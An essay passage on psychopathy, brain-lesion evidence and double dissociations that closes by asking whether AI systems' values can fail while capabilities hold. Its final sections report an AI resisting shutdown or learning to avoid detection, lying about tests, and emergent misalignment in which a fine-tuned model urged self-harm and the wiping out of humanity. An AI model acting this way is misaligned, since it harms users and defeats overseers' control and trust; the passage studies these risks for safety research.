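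Jeanette Kennett, who also defended internalism, argues that psychopaths are rational only in the short term, if at all. A psychopath may decide to become a professional athlete and switch to medicine the same day, with no training for either and no plan to get any. In her view, a rational agent must be able to step back from a desire, ask whether it is a good reason to act, and stick to the answer. Children begin to do this at about the age when they learn to tell moral rules from conventions, which she takes as a sign that the abilities are linked. This is weak evidence, because children learn many other things at that age.

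Many imprudent people are kind, which is a bigger difficulty for Maibom and Kennett. A compulsive gambler can ruin himself and still feel terribly guilty about what he has done to his family. General difficulty with planning therefore can't be enough to make someone callous. Rationalists need to identify a more specific failure of reason that such gamblers don't share.

Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti doubt that psychopaths are irrational. They argue that psychopaths sometimes miss information about how to reach their goals, much as Newman's attention theory suggests, but can use it when they have it. A man who doesn't notice a warning isn't irrational for failing to act on it, but he is still less able to look after his own interests.

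Some rationalists also use "irrational" to mean more than imprudent. Michael Smith, whose view Zarpentine discusses, holds that anyone who judges an act to be right but isn't motivated to do it is practically irrational. A banker who judged that he ought to be honest, felt no motivation to be, and grew rich by fraud would count as irrational, however well he looked after himself. Psychopaths could therefore be irrational in this sense whether or not they have lost a capability.

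Imprudence may also come from what someone values. Maibom (2018), in *What Can Philosophers Learn from Psychopathy?*, asks philosophers to pay more attention to the difference between abilities and interests, and it matters here too. Economists often describe how people value delayed outcomes with the formula

worth now = worth when it comes ÷ (1 + k × years of delay)

where a higher k means that the person cares less about the future. Suppose a robbery brings $200 at once and a punishment a year later that is as bad as losing $1,000. For someone with a k of 1, the punishment counts as a loss of $500 now, so he stays honest. For someone with a k of 9 it counts as only $100, so he commits the robbery. Both have done the sum correctly, but the second man cares little about his own future. If he also wants to be free and well off in ten years' time, he is failing by his own standards. If he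 really wants only tonight's beer, it is less clear that he is failing at anything.

### Psychopaths who do well

Cleckley also described businessmen and doctors who had some psychopathic traits but kept up respectable careers. Researchers now call this "successful psychopathy". Wallace, Cunningham and Fido (2026) describe such people as callous and unemotional at their core, but having other traits that help them in business and social life. If such people are common, lacking concern for others doesn't usually prevent people from pursuing their own interests.

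Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled 92 studies and found only a weak relation between psychopathic tendencies and leadership. Landay and Harms report that people with these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders, and that their employees strongly disliked them. A selfish person may not mind being a poor leader, but even the advantage in becoming one was small. Films and newspapers suggest that psychopaths run many large companies, but Credé told Medical Xpress (2018) that there was no evidence of them filling every executive suite.

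The advantage may also come from boldness. The psychologist Hedwig Eisenbarth describes an earlier study in PsyPost's *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with lower occupational prestige* (2022). People with more "fearless dominance", a mix of boldness and social confidence, were more successful at work, while people with more "self-centred impulsivity" were less so. According to PsyPost's *New insights into the personal costs of psychopathy*, bold traits may protect people from problems such as low life satisfaction, but are more often unrelated to them.

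A firefighter can be bold and care deeply about other people, so the success of bold people doesn't show that callous people can look after themselves. Researchers who find a successful "psychopath" therefore need to check that he is callous. *Distinct Variants of Extreme Psychopathic Individuals in Society at Large* (Drislane, Patrick and colleagues, 2014) found more than one type among 193 men from the general population with psychopathy scores in the top 5%.

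People who habitually manipulate others are not necessarily good at it. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* notes that researchers often assume, on little evidence, that the habit and the skill go together.

Psychopathic violence can look calculated. In 2002 Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter studied 125 Canadian homicide offenders. They classed 93% of the killings by psychopathic offenders as mainly instrumental, meaning that the killer wanted something such as money, compared with 48% of the killings by others. But in 2014 Julie Blais and her colleagues pooled studies of violence and found that psychopathy was also related to violent reactions to provocation. Violence with a purpose can still be foolish, and all the killers in the 2002 study had ended up in prison.

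### Rejecting free money

Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010), in *Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, compared psychopathic prisoners with patients from earlier studies who had ventromedial prefrontal damage. They tested 47 men in a Wisconsin prison. Twelve scored at least 30 on Hare's psychopathy checklist. Six of these had low anxiety and six had higher anxiety, groups known in other studies as "primary" and "secondary" psychopaths. Another 22 men scored 20 or less.

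In the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, each man considered 19 offers to split $10. The offers supposedly came from inmates in another state, but the researchers had made them up. Fifteen of them gave him only $1, $2 or $3. He then made an offer of his own. Finally, he played the dictator game, in which he divided $10 and the other player had to accept the result. The researchers paid each man real money for some of his choices, picked at random.

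An egoist who wants only money should accept every offer and keep all $10 in the dictator game. The low-anxious psychopaths kept more than most people but rejected many of the offers:

| Group | Accepted every offer | Split the money evenly in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Low-anxious psychopaths | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Other psychopaths | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Non-psychopathic prisoners | 12 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
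| vmPFC patients | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 |

The low-anxious psychopaths accepted 63% of the $3 offers, 17% of the $2 offers and 10% of the $1 offers. The vmPFC patients accepted 62%, 26% and 5%. The 15 low offers totaled $30, and at these rates either group would accept about $12 of it. The 47 prisoners as a whole accepted about $21 on average.

Yet the low-anxious psychopaths were aware of their own interests. They offered the other player 52% of the money on average when he could refuse, but only 25% when he couldn't. The vmPFC patients offered 40% and 9%. Both groups seem to have understood that a stranger might reject a low offer.

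Koenigs and colleagues suggest that both groups reflect too little on their own feelings and on how their actions affect others. If so, they would fail to restrain their anger at a low offer and feel little guilt about making one. Money may also seem too abstract to them unless they get it immediately. Or some of the men may have thought that punishing an insult was worth a dollar or two, in which case rejecting the offer wasn't a mistake.

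Each group in this comparison had only six or seven people, so even the large gap between offers of 25% and 9% in the dictator game could be due to chance, and the study can't establish that the two groups are alike. Low anxiety alone didn't explain the results, because non-psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety played much like those with high anxiety. Scores on Hare's Factor 1, which includes callousness, didn't predict the men's choices either.

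Other studies of these games conflict. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Decision-Making in Offender Populations* describes one by Radke and colleagues, in which 18 psychopathic offenders responded to offers much as healthy men did. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* cites research by Osumi and Ohira in which people with strong psychopathic tendencies accepted unfair offers more often than others did, which is the self-interested choice. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* (Kuper-Smith, Voulgaris and colleagues, 2024) found no relation between psychopathy and choices in several games, but the money was imaginary and only five of the 35 prisoners scored 25 or more for psychopathy.

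*Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, which pools studies of economic games, reports that people with more psychopathic traits cooperate less but take the threat of retaliation into account as much as others do. Whether they end up with more or less money depends on the game. These findings give some support to the idea that such people are competent egoists, at least in games that last a few minutes.

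Brain scans don't offer much support for the parallel with vmPFC damage. In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (2024), Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, including Koenigs, reviewed 101 studies. They found no significant relation to psychopathy in 85% of 1,573 tests of the vmPFC and two neighbouring regions. But the review left out comparisons between low-anxious and high-anxious psychopaths, so it doesn't directly test whether the low-anxious group has a problem in the vmPFC.

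### Callous but not impulsive

Psychopathic people seem to be imprudent mainly because they are impulsive. *Executive functions in psychopathy*, a meta-analysis, found that they were slightly worse at planning and at holding back responses. These deficits were specific to impulsive and antisocial traits, and people with stronger interpersonal and affective traits had none and sometimes did better than others. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* similarly linked offenders' risky choices on the gambling task to the antisocial factor. In a Dutch study that Vaurio and colleagues mention, female forensic patients with higher scores for interpersonal traits such as charm were less likely to die during the study.

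People who are callous but not impulsive probably keep most of their ability to plan. This supports the view that people can lack concern for others and still look after their own interests, but the evidence has two large gaps.

Planning tests don't show whether someone can run his own life, as EVR's case showed. A callous person might solve every puzzle on such a test and still drift from job to job for decades.

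The interpersonal and affective traits include boldness and charm as well as callousness. Boldness and charm could mask the harm callousness does to a person's own interests, as charm masked the link between callousness and lower IQ. Callous pupils' lower school marks may be an example of such harm.

A better study would recruit thousands of teenagers from the general population and measure callousness, impulsiveness and boldness separately, along with IQ and family income. Researchers would ask the teenagers what they wanted from life, repeat the question every few years, and use official records to follow their earnings, debts, convictions and health into middle age. The important group, those who were very callous but no more impulsive than average, would be hard to find. If the two traits correlate at 0.5, only about one in six of the most callous tenth would be below average in impulsiveness,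 or roughly 160 people in a sample of 10,000.

The study would also have to find out why people failed. A callous man might plan carefully and still lose his business because nobody trusted him, in which case his values would have caused the failure, not poor planning. But if callous people who weren't impulsive kept abandoning their own plans, even for goals that required no help from others, their lack of concern for others would seem to come with a loss of capability. If they kept to their plans as well as equally intelligent people who cared about others, they would be competent egoists, unlike most psychopaths in prison.

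## What can such cases prove about separate components of the mind?

None of the four conditions removes concern for others and leaves everything else intact. Neuropsychologists rarely see a patient who has lost only one capacity, so they usually work out how the mind is divided by comparing patients who have lost different ones.

### Why one kind of patient isn't enough

*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) describes a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but can't run. Walking and running use the same knee, but running puts more strain on it. A single dissociation like this may therefore show only that one task is harder. The case of EVR, who had a superior IQ but went bankrupt after his operation, raises the same doubt. Perhaps managing one's life is harder than an IQ test, and he had lost a little of something that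 both require.

A single case can still refute a theory. EVR's case shows that high intelligence and a normal upbringing aren't enough to keep someone's life in order. But to argue for separate components, researchers want a double dissociation, in which other patients show the reverse pattern.

Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, gives a famous example from memory research. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could still repeat six digits in order but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. This fitted the accepted theory that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, since the operation could have damaged just the last step. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied KF, who had a head injury. He could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. His case suggested that information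 can also reach long-term memory by another route.

Not every pair of opposite patients is this informative. Suppose that healthy people score 100 on a test of reasoning and 100 on a measure of conduct, and consider four invented patients:

| Patient | Reasoning | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Carl | 90 | 70 |
| Dora | 10 | 20 |
| Erik | 90 | 40 |
| Fay | 40 | 90 |

Damage to one shared resource could produce what looks like a double dissociation, with Carl doing better on reasoning than on conduct and Dora doing the reverse. If Carl had lost 30% of the resource, he might score 10 points lower on reasoning and 30 lower on conduct, while Dora, having lost 80%, might score 90 lower on reasoning and 80 lower on conduct. Dora does worse than Carl on both tests, which is a warning sign that their damage may differ only in severity.

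Erik scored higher than Fay on the reasoning test but lower on the conduct test. If both tests drew on a single resource, Erik would need to have both more and less of it left than Fay. Shallice pointed out in 1988 that only a cross-over like this rules out the explanation that one task is harder than the other.

Davies treats even a cross-over double dissociation as evidence for separate components, not proof. It favours them if they would make the pattern more likely than the rival explanations would. Two systems might both contribute to both tasks, but in different proportions. Or there may be no separate parts. In Shallice's example, two people have blind spots in different places, so each can see what the other can't, although nobody would say that each place in the visual field has its own system.

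### Good conduct with a damaged intellect

A counterpart to EVR would be someone whose intellect is poor but who treats people well. Many people with Alzheimer's disease or intellectual disabilities fit this description. Williams syndrome, for example, is a genetic condition in which the average IQ is around 60. Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan had an experimenter pretend to hurt her knee in front of children with the syndrome. These children showed more concern than children with a different genetic condition and similar IQs. People with Williams syndrome also tend to trust strangers too readily and have trouble keeping friends, so their concern for others is stronger than their social skills.

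Frontal damage can also impair thinking without making people antisocial. Blair and Cipolotti's patient C.L.A. had severe executive problems and normal social behaviour. Neurologists have long described a similar pattern after damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the frontal lobes. But de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues cite cases of acquired sociopathy after damage to that area, and others after damage to the front of the temporal lobes, the thalamus or the brainstem. Most of the patients with damage outside the vmPFC also had more basic symptoms, such as sleepiness or overeating, which suggests that the injury had disrupted several systems.

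Amnesia is a narrower loss, since people with severe amnesia can have normal IQs. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* quotes Suzanne Corkin describing HM as altruistic and courteous, with "high moral standards". He told her he was glad that what his surgeon learned from him had helped other people. The paper treats these as anecdotes, and HM also had few chances to behave badly because he needed constant care.

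Experiments with amnesic patients have produced conflicting results. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues tested five men with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, who reasoned as well as healthy men of the same age. They used the same 50 scenarios that Koenigs, Young and their colleagues had given to vmPFC patients. The amnesic men were less willing than healthy men to harm one person to save several, while the vmPFC patients had been more willing. The amnesic men also had stronger skin responses and said they had followed their emotional instinct. McCormick and colleagues think that the men had trouble picturing the consequences of their choices, so nothing counteracted their horror at the harmful act. If so, the results may not show that moral concern survives the loss of memory.

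In *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* (2013), Beadle, Tranel and colleagues report that three amnesic patients, with IQs from 84 to 98, gave themselves lower empathy ratings than three healthy people gave themselves. When the researchers tried to arouse empathy, empathy ratings and helpfulness increased in the healthy group but not in the patients. Families of some amnesic patients had also told the team that the patients had become less compassionate. Three patients are very few, and people with amnesia may misjudge how often they comfort friends because they can't remember recent events. But the study is a reason not to rely on HM. Intellectual disability and Alzheimer's disease provide better reverse cases than amnesia.

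### A map of 344 injuries

Individual patients can't show which part of the brain matters, because their injuries usually cover a large area. In *Lesion mapping of cognitive control and value-based decision making*, Gläscher, Adolphs and colleagues (2012) therefore combined University of Iowa registry records of 344 people with brain damage, 165 of whom had damage in the frontal lobes.

The researchers used scores on the Iowa Gambling Task to measure valuation and four other tests to measure executive functions: switching between two sequences, sorting cards by a rule that changed, naming the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour, and listing as many words as possible. They removed the effects of verbal ability, spatial ability and memory from all the scores. Then they divided the brain into tiny cubes and, for each cube, compared the scores of people with and without damage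 there.

Low scores on the executive tests were associated mainly with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Low scores on the gambling task were associated with damage to the vmPFC, especially on the left, and to some other areas near the front of the brain. The regions linked to the gambling task had essentially no overlap with those linked to any executive test. People with more extensive vmPFC damage tended to score lower on the gambling task (r = −0.37).

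This is much stronger evidence than two striking cases, but the overlap could leave out areas that matter moderately for both kinds of test, because a cube counts towards a region only if the difference there is statistically significant. Only 62 people had taken all five tests. Their results clearly confirmed the regions for the gambling task and the switching test, but were less clear for the other three.

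The map also doesn't include moral conduct, and the contrast between J.S. and C.L.A. suggests that the gambling task is a poor substitute for it. The map does show that choosing by value and controlling one's thinking depend on largely different parts of the frontal lobes.

### A double dissociation without separate modules

In the 1990s David Plaut showed that a double dissociation can arise in a system that has no separate modules for the two tasks. He was trying to explain the reading problems of two patients. One could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and the other could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Plaut's result means that this pattern, though suggestive, does not prove that the brain handles the two kinds of word in different places.

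Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, instead examined an artificial neural network that he and Shallice had built. Its simple units were joined by connections whose strengths changed as it learned 40 words. Bullinaria describes the design in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Letter units fed into a small layer of intermediate units, which activated 98 units that stood for features of meaning, and further connections led from meaning to pronunciation. The meaning units were also connected in a loop with ten "clean-up" units. The network used all of these connections for every word.

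The network first produced a rough version of a word's meaning from its letters, and the loop then corrected the errors. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones, and these features tended to occur together, so the loop could fill in any that were missing. Abstract words depended more on an accurate first version.

Removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units harmed abstract words more than concrete ones, while removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more. This is a double dissociation, although no part of the network was reserved for either kind of word.

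Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler network with only letter units and meaning units. They made 100 damaged copies to simulate 100 patients. When they removed connections from the letter units, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. When they damaged the connections among the meaning units, the only deficit pattern was worse performance on concrete words. So even random damage to the same set of connections can produce opposite deficits.

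Bullinaria thinks such results threaten the usual inference less than they seem to. In small networks, one unit can matter so much that it acts like a module, and losing it produces odd deficits by chance. These accidental double dissociations disappeared in the larger networks he tested. He accepts Plaut's result but attributes it to two sets of connections that contribute differently to the two kinds of word. He thinks whether to call them modules is mostly a question of terminology.

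Intelligence and conduct could be related in a similar way. One large system might both solve puzzles and guide behavior toward other people, but rely more on some connections for the first task and more on others for the second. Patients like EVR would then not show that the brain has a moral module. But damage in different places would still have different effects, so Plaut's network does not contradict the claim that intelligence and conduct depend on partly different tissue.

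### Striking patients

Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 copies and removed a random 1% of the connections from each. According to Davies, 126 copies could still handle regular verbs but did badly on irregular ones, and a single copy did the reverse. The chance that two random copies would form this double dissociation is about 1.3 in a million. But a researcher who searched all the copies could find the one with the reverse pattern and publish it beside any of the 126. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes the same point about another network, whose apparent double dissociations were just the two ends of a bell curve.

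Researchers select patients in a similar way. Bullinaria notes that the patients with the clearest dissociations become the best known. EVR became famous because his test scores contrasted so sharply with his life. Researchers rarely write case reports about patients whose intellect and conduct both declined slightly.

This is a good reason to distrust single cases, but it doesn't explain the results of group studies such as Lockwood and colleagues' effort experiment. The same deficit would not keep appearing by chance after damage to the same place. When the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, he required the two patients to have damage in different places. Many later researchers dropped this requirement, but Davies argues that the location of the damage can still strengthen the evidence.

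Reasoning from single cases also assumes that all healthy minds have the same basic structure, which may not be quite true. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues describe four matched patients with vmPFC damage on one side. The man with right-sided damage and the woman with left-sided damage became sociopathic, but the man with left-sided damage and the woman with right-sided damage did not. Four cases are too few to establish a sex difference, but if the difference is real, an injury that makes one person sociopathic can leave another person's conduct intact.

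### Brains that are still developing

Researchers who study adult patients usually assume that damage removes parts of the mind without adding new ones or rearranging the rest. This assumption is much less plausible for children. After an early injury, other parts of the brain may take over some of the lost functions, so what the child can do later may not show how a healthy brain is organised.

A missing input can also distort learning in a system that is otherwise intact. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained one network on both regular past tenses such as "liked" and irregular ones such as "went". They interfered with it in two ways from the start of training:

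| Condition | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections missing | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending inaudible 60% of the time | 38% | 97% |

With few connections, the network had trouble learning the particular sound combinations that irregular verbs require. In the other condition, it often didn't receive the "-ed" ending it was supposed to learn. The same network had learned both regular and irregular verbs, though someone who saw only the results might infer that they have separate modules.

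Callous children may be more like the network that couldn't detect the ending. If Blair is right, the signal they miss is other people's distress. Their ability to learn could be normal, and they would lack an input to moral learning, not a separate moral component. The same doubt about a separate component applies to the contrast between callous and autistic boys, and to the woman injured at 15 months, who ignored punishment.

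### Unequal measures

Intelligence is easier to measure than conduct. If people take a full Wechsler test twice, their two IQ scores correlate at about 0.95. Beadle and colleagues report retest correlations of 0.61 to 0.81 for the scales of a standard empathy questionnaire. One of their patients scored 36 on another empathy questionnaire the first time and 54 the second. These questionnaires also measure what people say about themselves rather than how they behave.

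Unreliable measures make two things look less related than they are. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.38. A weak relation between intelligence and conduct may therefore be partly an artefact of measurement error. But measurement error can't explain why psychopathy and IQ are so weakly related, because correcting for the same reliabilities would only strengthen the pooled correlation from −0.07 to −0.09.

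The problem is more serious for individual patients. Davies cites a proposal that researchers should speak of a dissociation only if the difference between a patient's two scores is statistically significant. EVR's troubles were hardly a measurement error, but he had an IQ score and no score for conduct, so nobody can measure how far his conduct declined or compare that decline with a change in IQ.

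### Three claims of increasing strength

Intelligence and good moral conduct can each occur without the other. Many psychopathic prisoners have normal IQs, while many people with intellectual disabilities or Alzheimer's disease treat others well. This conclusion requires only that such people exist, so it holds however the brain is organised and even if researchers selected striking patients.

There is also fairly good evidence that intelligence and moral conduct depend on partly different brain tissue. Gläscher and colleagues' map separates valuation from executive functions, and Lockwood and colleagues' experiment links the vmPFC to helping others. But no one has found tissue that serves only moral conduct, and the vmPFC patients in Schneider and Koenigs' review had lost abilities as well as concern for others.

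A much stronger claim is that moral conduct and intelligence could each be changed at will without affecting the other. The evidence doesn't establish this, because injuries and diseases mostly remove abilities, and nobody chooses which ones. Cutting a person's optic nerve doesn't affect their intelligence, but it doesn't follow that a surgeon could choose what the person sees without affecting how they think. To test the claim, researchers would have to increase and decrease people's concern for others by known amounts and check each time whether their reasoning, planning and learning had changed. The closest existing evidence comes from programmes that worked with parents, but these reduced callous-unemotional traits too slightly to show whether a large change would affect intelligence.

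## Do these cases show that an AI system's values can fail while its capabilities hold?

Researchers can copy an AI system, train the copy to behave better or worse, and give both versions the same tests to see whether their reasoning differs. This is close to raising or lowering the system's concern for others, which researchers can't do with a person. Such experiments are recent, and people who argue about whether AI will have good values have long relied on comparisons with humans, including psychopaths.

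AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's goals and conduct match what people want of it. A system that writes excellent code and lies about having tested it is capable but badly aligned.

### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. His best-known example is an extremely intelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might fully understand that people object to its plans, but it would give their objections no weight.

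The thesis is only about what is possible, so it would still hold if clever people were usually kinder. The weak correlation between psychopathy and IQ therefore neither supports nor refutes it. Humans are also a tiny sample of all the minds that could exist.

The human cases help against one objection, that any intelligent being would work out what is right and then do it. A callous man with an IQ of 120 has a human brain, speaks a human language and has heard years of moral instruction, and he still isn't moved by it. An opponent can reply that 120 isn't very high, and that a much greater intelligence would see something he has missed. Psychopaths also mostly want what other people want, such as money, sex and status, so they show that an intelligent mind can have little concern for others, but not that it could have a goal unlike any human's, such as caring only about making paperclips.

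### Do values or skills carry over better?

Even if a highly intelligent system can have bad values, developers might easily avoid building one. Much of the dispute is about what happens when a system that behaved well in training faces situations unlike any it was trained on. A skill or value "generalises" if it carries over to these new situations.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalise better than alignment. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Sharp left turn discourse*, gives the reason that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects bad values. A system that suddenly became much better at physics and biology might therefore keep its new skills but lose its good conduct, which had only fitted the training situations. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise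 well* adds that training favours simple solutions, which helps smart behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behaviour.

Beren Millidge (in 2024) and Quintin Pope argued for the opposite view. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. Young children know what they want years before they can get much of it for themselves.
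2. An AI system that learns from human writing and feedback will therefore learn what people value before it can do anything very dangerous.
3. It can apply those values to things nobody can do yet. Byrnes, summarising their view, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one.
4. So as the system becomes more capable, its values will carry over to new situations at least as well as its skills do.

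Callous children show a gap in this argument. Preferences do come before skills, but they needn't be kind. A callous boy also knows early on what he wants, and it may be another child's toy. The second premise has a similar problem. Most psychopathic adults know that theft is wrong, and an AI system could likewise know what people value without caring about it.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but he thinks that early understanding makes the motivation more likely. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors aim at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes, whereas a language model learns early in its training what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean.

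Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it learns as brains do, is much more pessimistic. (He uses the word "sociopath" for the people whom most researchers call psychopaths.) His argument, which he makes most directly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), can be put like this:

1. Most people are kind mainly because they have innate social drives, including compassion.
2. Sociopaths have much weaker versions of these drives and can still be smart, so intelligence doesn't supply them.
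3. An AI system can go far beyond human knowledge only by searching for whatever actions best achieve its goals.
4. Such a search is ruthless unless something restrains it. A system that is supposed to make someone happy might drug him, and one that learns that lying is bad might in fact learn that getting caught is bad.
5. Nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent of the human social drives.
6. So superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will be ruthless by default.

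The human evidence bears on the first two premises. It supports the second fairly well if "smart" means scoring normally on tests, though many psychopathic people run their own lives badly.

Genes and upbringing both seem to matter, and each can partly make up for the other. Pope and Nora Belrose give much of the credit for people's good behaviour to role models, rewards and punishments. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes replies that this is almost as absurd as crediting parents with the four chambers of their children's hearts. But parenting doesn't change how many chambers a heart grows, while in Hyde's adoption study the inherited risk of callousness disappeared when the adoptive mother gave a lot of praise.

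### Objections to the sociopath comparison

In Byrnes's 2026 essay, an imaginary optimist points out that very few people are sociopaths and that today's language models aren't either. Byrnes answers that AI algorithms differ from each other far more than people do. The kind he worries about would learn much as brains do, and he thinks it would be profoundly different from today's language models. If he is right, we can infer little about it from how rare sociopaths are among the minds we know. But the same reasoning limits what he can infer from sociopaths, because their minds are human. They get angry, want to impress people and can respond to someone's pain when asked to, so they aren't examples of minds without social drives.

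Language models are a harder case for Byrnes because they learn from human text. He agrees that imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless, keeps them from being ruthless now. He sees two possibilities. Language models may keep relying on imitation, but then they will never get far beyond human knowledge and some other kind of AI will overtake them. Or developers will add enough goal-directed search to take them further, which will also make them ruthless. Since he wrote this, AI systems have proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, which makes the first possibility look less likely.

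A reader of the essay objected that human inventors pursue goals without losing their social drives, and that a system that started out by imitating people might do the same. Byrnes doubts it. He thinks a model can imitate someone who has studied a subject for a month, but not how that person learned during the month. He expects the influence of human text to fade if a model has to learn on its own for the equivalent of centuries. Evidence about psychopaths can't settle this disagreement, because no human started as an imitation of others and then outgrew it.

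Another objection is that a sociopath who had grown up with completely different experiences might have learned different values. Kochanska found that fearless toddlers developed a stronger conscience if they were close to their mothers, which gives this some support. But on Blair's account, how unpleasant a child finds other people's distress limits what experience can teach her.

Byrnes makes a related point with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It developed millions of fine judgments about positions from a simple reward: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If its programmers had reversed the reward, almost all of those judgments would have been different. Developers therefore need to get the reward right as well as the data.

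Finally, people with lower IQs commit more crime, but this doesn't necessarily mean that intelligence improves people's values. Clever people have more ways to earn money legally and more to lose from a conviction, so many of them would obey the law even if they cared about nobody. An AI system that behaved well only for reasons like these might stop once it could get away with behaving badly.

### Machines with something to lose

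Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* explains the reasoning behind a proposal for AI by Antonio Damasio, who described EVR. Developers have mostly trained AI systems to predict people's emotions and respond sympathetically, which is also how sociopaths manage socially. But sociopaths at least fear what may happen to themselves, whereas a machine has no pain or death to fear.

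In 2019 Damasio and Kingson Man proposed giving machines a kind of vulnerability. A machine would monitor internal variables that represent its health and try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio also wants the machine to treat harm to others as if it were harm to itself. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites a related warning from Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) that a system able to read people's weaknesses but not share their feelings could use those weaknesses to manipulate them.

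The human cases suggest that vulnerability alone wouldn't be enough. The psychopathic prisoners in Decety's study showed a typical response when they imagined themselves in pain, but not when they imagined someone else in pain. Damasio's proposal therefore depends mostly on its second part, which nobody knows how to build reliably. A machine that tries to protect itself may also resist being switched off. Crable notes that threatening an AI system with a shutdown could teach it to avoid detection.

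### Values that broke and values that never formed

Soares fears that a system with apparently good values will lose them as it becomes more capable. None of the four conditions shows this happening, because callous children and psychopathic adults never fully acquired concern for others, while EVR and people with frontotemporal dementia changed because of brain damage. The cases are therefore only indirect evidence of how greater capability affects conduct.

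Ordinary childhood is a closer comparison. Between the ages of three and 25, people become much more capable, and most don't stop caring about others. This is mildly encouraging, but parents, teachers and friends correct a child throughout, and no child grows so powerful that the rest of the world can't stop her.

Byrnes makes a different comparison in *Sharp left turn discourse*, imagining a designer who made human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted them to spread their genes. She gave them hunger, a liking for sweet food and a sex drive, tested them in Africa and found that they did what she wanted. When she comes back today, they have contraception, video games and Coca-Cola. Their drives haven't changed, but they have invented options she never tested. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have responded to arguments of this kind by saying that people haven't died out and that most still want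 children.

The story shows how growing capability can lead harmless drives to produce unexpected results. But the failure, from the designer's point of view, was that people had fewer descendants, and better technology hasn't made humans as a species sociopathic.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extra training on computer code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment" because training in one kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds.

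Evans favours the explanation that the model changes the character it plays. He told Qureshi (2026), in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a chatbot's answers come from a simulated assistant, which is normally helpful and honest. Someone who secretly writes unsafe code but is virtuous in every other way would be very odd, and human writing contains few such people, so a generally malicious assistant fits the training examples more naturally. In another experiment, his team trained a model on 90 harmless facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views.

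A model that gives bad answers might simply have become worse at answering. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured conduct and capability separately. They took eight models and gave each of them 13 different kinds of narrow training, then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out questions on the subject of the training. They measured the change in each behaviour as

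shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model behaved badly in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The capability tests covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and following instructions. These are the averages over all 13 kinds of training:

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in capability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
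|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | −6.7 | −23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | −1.7 | −11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | +1.0 | −27 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | +1.3 | −14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | −5.9 | −17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | +0.6 | −13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | +0.3 | −1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | +0.2 | 0 |

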